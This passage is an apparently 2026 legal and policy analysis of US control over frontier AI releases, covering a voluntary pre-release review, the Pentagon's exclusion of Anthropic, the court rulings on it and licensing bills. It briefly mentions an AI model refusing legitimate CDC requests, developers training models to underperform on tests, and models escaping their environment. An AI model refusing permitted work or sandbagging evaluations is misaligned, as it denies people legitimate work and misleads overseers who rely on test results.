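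Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. This is odd, because a check before release matters most for a model the developer cannot recall. Part of the explanation may be that many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a framework built on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for them. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering including open models later.

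The White House had not published the framework by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers or who has access to it. News coverage in November mentions neither its publication nor a change in its terms. On 17 November, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* still described the order's approach as voluntary, in contrast to a new House bill that would make reviews compulsory.

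Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The report is therefore due in February 2027.

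The Force has discussed the review, but nothing made public so far gives it power to approve or block a model. At its meeting on 12 November, Lutnick, Cairncross and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios talked about testing before release, in which participation was still voluntary. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this account to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg.

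The Force's members can still pressure developers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Force, vowed in an October interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). It is uncertain whether he counts declining a review as a failure to cooperate, so a developer's lawyers would probably advise against declining.

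By November the Force was also offering incentives. Officials at the meeting asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that more companies would come forward, according to Shorouk News.

### Does the review amount to a licence?

The June order does not require developers to consult anyone before releasing a closed frontier model, so the review is not legally a licence. As Just Security points out, Trump cited no statute that would allow a permit requirement, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to impose one without a plausible statutory basis.

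"De facto licensing" is the better term, because OpenAI waited for consent to release GPT-5.6. That one clear case doesn't establish that every leading developer has waited since. The few developers that make the strongest closed models have the most reason to wait. Smaller companies probably fall outside the review.

The criteria are harder to find out than those for an ordinary licence, such as one to drive a lorry, where applicants can look up what the test involves. Developers have no way to look up the NSA's threshold, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate".

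The review has no known appeal process. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to make officials finish within 30 days. The developer can still rely on other law. If Commerce sent another export-control letter, the developer could challenge it under the Constitution or, where it applies, the Administrative Procedure Act. But a company that agrees to a request has no binding order to challenge, and OpenAI would have struggled to persuade a judge that the government, rather than its own choice, had caused any loss.

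The government's consent also gives a developer little security. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5, but the licence requirement came three days after the launch. Informal approval does not bring the warning and chance to comply that a federal licence holder normally gets, unless a court treats that approval as a "form of permission" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

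### The case for a voluntary and partly secret review

Trump gives his reasons in the opening section of the order. He credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and his refusal to burden it with regulation, but accepts that advanced models raise security problems that agencies must handle together. A voluntary review lets the government see those models without waiting for Congress, and officials can change the tests as models improve.

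As written, the order largely follows advice from some opponents of licensing. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models to the Commerce Department for voluntary testing since 2024. It endorsed a proposal for developers to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new legislation. It also warned that a regulatory "choke point" would eventually become a political tool.

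There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Hostile governments would learn from published tests which abilities the NSA fears most, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests and stay below the threshold. Companies also need to know that their trade secrets are safe before they hand over an unreleased model. These reasons justify secrecy about the test questions and the models, but an attacker would gain nothing from knowing which office runs the review, how long it takes or how a developer can dispute the result.

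### What the critics object to

Conner argues that Trump has taken control of frontier releases without authority from Congress, and that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He says officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested release its own. He doesn't claim that either has happened.

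He accepts some government restrictions. He concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and he wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-leaning think tank behind *What Should Be Done* (2026), reaches a similar diagnosis. Its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary tests would become a mandatory approval system, and by 26 June considered the prediction confirmed.

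Secrecy may also help the largest companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. People in the industry cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) say that companies that missed the August briefing may decline a review because they know too little about it.

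Mingyan Liu raises a more technical objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). As she reads the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserves to be one. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The research centres take no money from AI developers, but they work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political favouritism.

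### When a report arrives after release

The review uses the government's own tests, so officials do not have to rely on a competitor's claims. But it covers only the period before release, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 came two days after the launch. Even if the benchmark had been ready, it might not have revealed the problem, because it measures what a model can do and Amazon's report concerned the model's safeguards.

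The order has no procedure for such a report. It does not name an office to receive the report, require officials to show it to the developer or set a deadline for a response. The closest provision is the clearinghouse in section 2, where the Treasury and other agencies work with companies to check software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Its staff could establish whether the vulnerabilities Fable 5 found were real, but judging Fable 5's safeguards would be a different task. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the ten voluntary practices for AI incidents that the three agencies issued in October include notifying the government, but they concern a developer's own training and testing.

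Officials who receive an outside report therefore still have the same two options as in June, asking the developer for a fix or sending an export-control letter. Four days after the Fable 5 shutdown, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how the administration's regulation would work.

Testing before release could still make the next decision better informed. If the NSA had already spent weeks testing a model, its staff could quickly repeat an outsider's test and compare the result with their own records. The benefit to the developer depends on whether officials share those records. If they keep them classified, the developer may have to answer both an outside report and a government test without having seen either.

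## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Three months before the Fable 5 order, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. The company learned the factual basis for that decision only after it sued. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. In September a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute.

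### From a contract dispute to a designation

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a mostly undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

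In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

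Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

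Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic. He also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company and said the decision was final.

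Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. On Monday 2 March he completed a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The designation took effect immediately and had no end date, though Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the department.

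Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" and adds the verb "manipulate". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 Act also lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) directly within 60 days. Anthropic therefore went to court in both California and Washington on 9 March.

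In California, government lawyers soon read the section 3252 designation more narrowly than Hegseth's post had suggested. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software that the Pentagon would use, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government later conceded that no statute authorised a ban on all commercial activity. But by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

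The two courts disagreed from the beginning. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

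### What Anthropic had lost, in Lin's view

Due process protects only liberty and property, so Lin first had to identify a protected interest. The Pentagon had not revoked a licence, and a company has no general right to win a government contract. She relied on the stigma-plus doctrine, under which damage to a person's reputation counts as a loss of liberty if the government also takes away a benefit to which the person has a legal right. In the Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, a law let officials publicly post the names of excessive drinkers, which was the stigma, and banned anyone from then selling them alcohol, which was the "plus".

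Lin's closest precedent involving a company was *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, on 18 August 2026. The Pentagon had put Hesai Technology, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that the label damaged the company's reputation and automatically made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. Hesai did not need to show that it would have won any of those contracts, only that it had lost the right to be considered for them on the same terms as everyone else.

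Anthropic's case was at least as strong. The designation officially labelled it an "adversary" of the United States, and the measures together barred it from all federal work and from any business with military contractors. The government argued that Anthropic's continued revenue growth showed it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after she blocked the measures.

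Under the doctrine, an AI developer can have a right to be heard even if it has no licence to lose. The doctrine fits a public designation best, but would be harder to apply to an export-control letter like Lutnick's, because Commerce sends such letters confidentially and without officially labelling the recipient an enemy.

### A mistake that a reply could have corrected

Lin then applied the three-factor *Mathews* test and found a serious error in Michael's memorandum. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

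Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model, and it goes into service only after the Pentagon approves it.

The evidence for this came from two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government offered nothing to contradict them, even though the Pentagon had tested and used the models itself. The government also did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found any tampering.

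The government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access to the model was "not DoW's [Department of War's] true concern".

Lin cited *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision, on the value of a chance to reply. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The court held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not require the government to disclose anything classified. The same procedure would have suited Anthropic,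 because the central error was about its own technology and the company could have explained the facts in a short letter.

Some of the Pentagon's material came from outsiders, but it did little to support the memorandum. Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks in a vendor's due diligence report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Michael also relied on a remark to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the remark as a sign of hostility.

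### No emergency

In an emergency, the government may act against a company before giving it a hearing, even if the risk of error is serious. Lin gives the example of freezing the assets of a suspected terrorist group, which could move its money if warned. The Pentagon faced no comparable emergency with Anthropic, which could not change the models already in use. The Pentagon also decided when to install new models, so it could have delayed an update it distrusted. The government had also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage.

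Where the government has shown no particular need for speed, *Hesai* requires that before labelling an organisation a national security risk, it give notice, disclose the unclassified material it intends to rely on, and allow a reply, at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit had earlier required the same for groups that the State Department listed as foreign terrorist organisations. This modest procedure is close to the letter and written reply that Eldridge had before losing his benefits.

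The government pointed out that section 3252 lets it limit disclosure in some circumstances. Lin accepted that the government can lawfully make many designations under the section without warning, for instance when the target is a foreign actor without due process rights or the danger is urgent. But the government gave no evidence that the need for secrecy had prevented it from notifying Anthropic, and it had filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

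Lin also ruled for Anthropic on grounds other than due process. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not at open disagreements about contract terms. The section also required Hegseth to decide whether less intrusive measures were available and explain his answer to Congress. He said none were, but did not discuss any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

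### Section 558 and the orders to stop using Claude

Trump's announcement led many agencies to drop Claude within days. Lin held that nine of them had issued orders without legal authority, contrary to section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act: the Treasury, the State Department, the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The eight civilian agencies had acted on Trump's directive, while the Department of War had acted on Hegseth's directive and designation. Lin held that these measures could not authorise the orders because they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

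The government described the changes as "internal IT housekeeping", saying that agencies were merely choosing among optional AI models. Lin rejected this description because agency after agency had said it was carrying out the president's directive, and each order made Anthropic lose a customer and the chance of future business. The claims against five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, failed because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

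Anthropic did not need a licence to win on this point, because her ruling did not rely on section 558(c), which protects only licence holders.

Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Hesai had won much less, because the D.C. Circuit found only a procedural fault, returned the matter to the Pentagon and left Hesai's label in place. A company that wins only because it wasn't given notice may therefore remain excluded while the agency follows the proper steps and reaches the same decision again.

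### The D.C. Circuit's wider definition of risk

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The main dispute was about what counts as a supply chain risk. Section 4713 defines it as the risk that someone may sabotage a covered product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives throughout the definition. The majority disagreed, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It held that the test is what a supplier does to the product, whatever its reasons, because "manipulate" does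 not always imply bad intent. It also held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks.

This reading made the error in Michael's memorandum much less important. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for national security users, once it was installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model, which Anthropic does not deny, and could in theory supply updates. The majority also thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations.

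A practical argument for this approach is that when a model refuses a lawful request during an operation, the developer's honesty about the restriction doesn't help the user. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, had criticised Lin's ruling on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when an AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin had left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and Thayer's argument supports that choice better than it supports a designation that also binds other companies.

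The larger problem is that the definition is now so broad that any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests manipulates it in the majority's sense. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may turn a power associated with hostile suppliers into one the government can use against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty for contractors.

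The exclusion also rested on Hegseth's findings that the risk was significant, that removal was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Requiring such findings could limit the power if courts examined them closely. At the hearing in May, however, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

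Henderson rejected the majority's reading of the statute, under which Anthropic's openness about its restrictions makes no difference. On her reading, that openness counts in Anthropic's favour, because the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an Argentine site's copy of a news report). She had already criticised Michael's memorandum in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as saying that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of maliciousness.

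### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The government's evidence included a case from 2025 in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the general commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the CDC's work, and an email in the record describes the issue as "almost resolved".

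The Pentagon's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode to Lin as one reason the department had lost trust in Anthropic. She found no evidence that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had handled them. She was deciding whether there was reason to fear sabotage by an adversary, and a fault that a supplier promptly helps to correct is poor evidence of that.

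The D.C. Circuit's majority took refusals more seriously. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had later resolved them. The firm does not name the agency, but the majority probably meant the CDC's problem, the only one of this kind that Lin describes. Under the wider definition, the refusals are relevant even if nobody meant harm, because they show that Anthropic's choices can block legitimate government work. A later fix may be enough for a health agency but may come too late for soldiers during an operation.

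Even so, the episode is weak evidence of the risk to the Pentagon. The commercial model has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request, while Claude Gov's monitoring can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The two versions may share some trained behaviour, so the CDC's experience was a reason to check whether Claude Gov would also refuse legitimate requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each model with prompts that imitated real tasks, and the results would have been much better evidence than a resolved problem with another version of the product.

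### Was the missing notice harmless?

Anthropic argued in Washington, as in California, that it should have had a chance to respond before the exclusion. It said the 2018 Act required this. Hegseth had found that an "urgent national security interest" called for immediate action. The majority treated the procedural shortfalls as harmless error, reasoning that hearing Anthropic first "would not have affected" his decision. Anthropic quotes this phrase in its rehearing petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

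Lin had rejected the same kind of argument a month earlier. Under the precedents she applied, an agency's mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the substance of the decision. Hegseth was plainly committed to his course, but she thought he might have changed his mind with more complete information. She quoted *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. That court's rulings in *Hesai* and against Anthropic came 38 days apart.

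The two rulings differ partly because they define risk differently. For Lin, the designation depended on whether Anthropic might secretly interfere with Claude, and the company had important facts to offer on that question. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and restricted its use, which nobody disputed. On that view, Anthropic was in a similar position to Love, the truck driver who admitted his convictions and could only have asked for leniency.

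The comparison is limited because Illinois revoked Love's licence almost automatically, while Hegseth had to judge how serious the risk was and whether a milder measure would do. Anthropic could have proposed extra testing of each model or a written guarantee about updates. It could also have corrected the claim that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim, so it is hard to be sure that it did not influence Hegseth in March.

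The best evidence for the majority is that the department did not change course after seeing Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic reported the department's decision on reconsideration to the court on 4 June, and the exclusion remained in force. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final in February, and reversing such an announcement is harder for an official than listening before making it. If a court accepts an official's refusal to change course as proof that notice would have been pointless, officials can avoid the duty to give notice by announcing early that nothing will change their minds.

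### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. The company argues that the majority has given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that he bypassed the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's due process precedents, and that the panel ignored evidence of retaliation. The conflict with *Hesai* may be the best reason for a rehearing, because the full court can settle a disagreement between its panels.

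Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request for a rehearing on 20 October (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the ruling defines a power over every company supplying AI to the government. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

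The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Lin's injunction protects Anthropic against the section 3252 designation and Trump's wider ban, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can still require its contractors to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

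## Proposals for a statutory licence

Trump's officials restricted Fable 5 under export law, and Hegseth excluded Anthropic under procurement law. Congress wrote neither law to decide who may offer an AI model to the public. A licensing statute could set out in advance who may take a model off the market, on what evidence, and how the developer can appeal. But the main proposals since 2023 describe how a company would get permission in far more detail than how it would lose it.

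### From the 2023 hearings to the 2025 bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. In September the subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing law. The framework would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

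Congress passed no such law, and Altman changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over a model's code, weights and training data on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, less than some frontier models cost to develop.

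The bill makes release depend on cooperation, so a developer that cooperated could still sell a model that did badly on every test. However, the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access to a system, so a developer that refused a request for its weights after launch would apparently have to stop serving the model until it complied. That would work much like a suspension, and the evidence would be simple, because the department would only have to show that it had not received the weights.

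A competitor's report of a jailbreak could not trigger this. The department could test the reported technique, since its tests must match or exceed the jailbreaks it expects in practice, but it would only report a bad result to the developer and include it in its advice to Congress. The bill provides for independent outside assessments where feasible, but has no complaints procedure and no appeal of its own.

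The senators left the question of a real licence for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress, based on the test results. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, makes the supporters' case in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that the programme would lay an institutional foundation for later rules. The White House was warning at the time that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

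### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains a much fuller design. ControlAI campaigns for stricter AI regulation and regards superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, as a threat to human survival. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, into an independent agency that issues three licences:

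- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. It would have to present detailed plans for managing risks in development and use, including how it would shut down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
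- A developer that builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the purpose and the sector. The agency would automatically approve an application that closely resembled a licensed one and added no significant capabilities.

The training threshold is a tenth of the one in the senators' bill, and the compute threshold is low for frontier training. A facility at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^25 operations. Doing so in 100 days would take more than ten times that speed. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, reach 10^17 at their rated speed, so the licence would cover many clusters too slow to train a frontier model in a practical time. A low threshold is still useful because a developer might otherwise avoid the licence by spreading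 its training over several smaller facilities.

ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities outright, even in models below the thresholds. The banned capabilities would be surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping the system's environment, and improving or developing other AI systems. The regulator could forbid a model to use outside networks even with the owner's authorisation, if it considered the extent of the access unsafe.

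ControlAI does not explain when a company would lose its licence. The closest it comes to revocation is an AI Security Board, staffed by experts, that could order the shutdown of "dangerous AI models or applications". The brief contains no test of danger for this purpose, no standard of proof, no channel for outside reports and no appeal. A developer that broke its own risk plan or built a prohibited capability would presumably risk losing its licence, but Congress would have to write that into the law.

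Existing law would fill part of the gap. Unless Congress provided otherwise, section 558(c) would protect the developer, and it could ask a federal court to review the board's decision. But the section's safety exception would probably apply in most of the cases that matter, because the board would be ordering a shutdown on the grounds that a model was dangerous. The developer would then take the model offline first and dispute the order afterwards, as Anthropic did in June.

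### Licensing the model, the company or the use

ControlAI's training licence and the senators' bill both regulate individual models according to the computing power used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this measure is becoming less useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power on each question. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside a California bill from that year that used the 10^26 threshold.

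The operations are also hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so a regulator would have to decide whether to include the repeated work, as well as the computing power used to generate artificial training data. If each state had its own law, one state might cover a model that another did not, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

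A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for such abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Such a law would also make outside reports more important, since the authority could rely less on the developer's own tests.

They would rather regulate the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. Jayapal's plan for bank-style charters would also regulate the company.

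Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on the rules that covered companies should follow. They mention possibilities ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections. They do not discuss revocation, outside reports about a licence holder, or appeals.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but bank regulators and courts already have ways of treating related companies as one. The harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models made by companies far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

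Regulating how AI is used moves much of the burden to deployers. ControlAI's application licence partly regulates use, because the applicant has to declare a purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI materially affected people's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. On their reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also point out that a user can hardly detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

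Whether a licence covers a model or a company affects what a third-party report can prove. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards of one model. Under a model licence, it would have been directly relevant, and revocation would not have affected Anthropic's other products. Under a company licence, it would have been one piece of evidence about how well Anthropic manages risk, and revocation could have taken all of the company's products off the market. With that much at stake, the three-factor test would strongly favour a hearing before revocation. An authority would also need milder sanctions, such as fines or additional conditions, because it could rarely justify closing a company over a single jailbreak.

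An informant's report may concern the developer's conduct rather than a model. An employee might reveal, for example, that the developer guards a valuable algorithm badly or has secretly abolished an internal safety body. Ball and Ramakrishnan use both as examples of dangers that rules about models would miss. A company licence could cover them, while the holder of a model licence might have broken none of its conditions. A licence for a particular use is the easiest to withdraw without wider damage. If borrowers showed that a bank's AI system misjudged loan applications, the bank could lose permission for that system while hospitals went on using the same model.

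### Who could stop a model under the 2026 proposals

Some American proposals from 2026, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft on unsafe models, include a power to stop a model. This power can leave a developer with less protection than a licence would, because section 558(c) would not apply. Unless the statute supplied its own procedure, the developer would have to rely on due process and court review of the order.

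Anthropic's bill would leave the decision to a federal judge. Outside assessments would count as evidence under the plan in Amodei's June essay, but an assessor who has had time to examine a model is in a different position from a competitor who telephones the Treasury secretary. Going to a judge need not take long, since US courts can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. Anthropic has an interest in a procedure that would have slowed the June order, and a rich company can afford litigation better than a small one. Still, a judge could have asked for Amazon's report and the results of any NSA test, which Anthropic could not obtain from officials that Friday.

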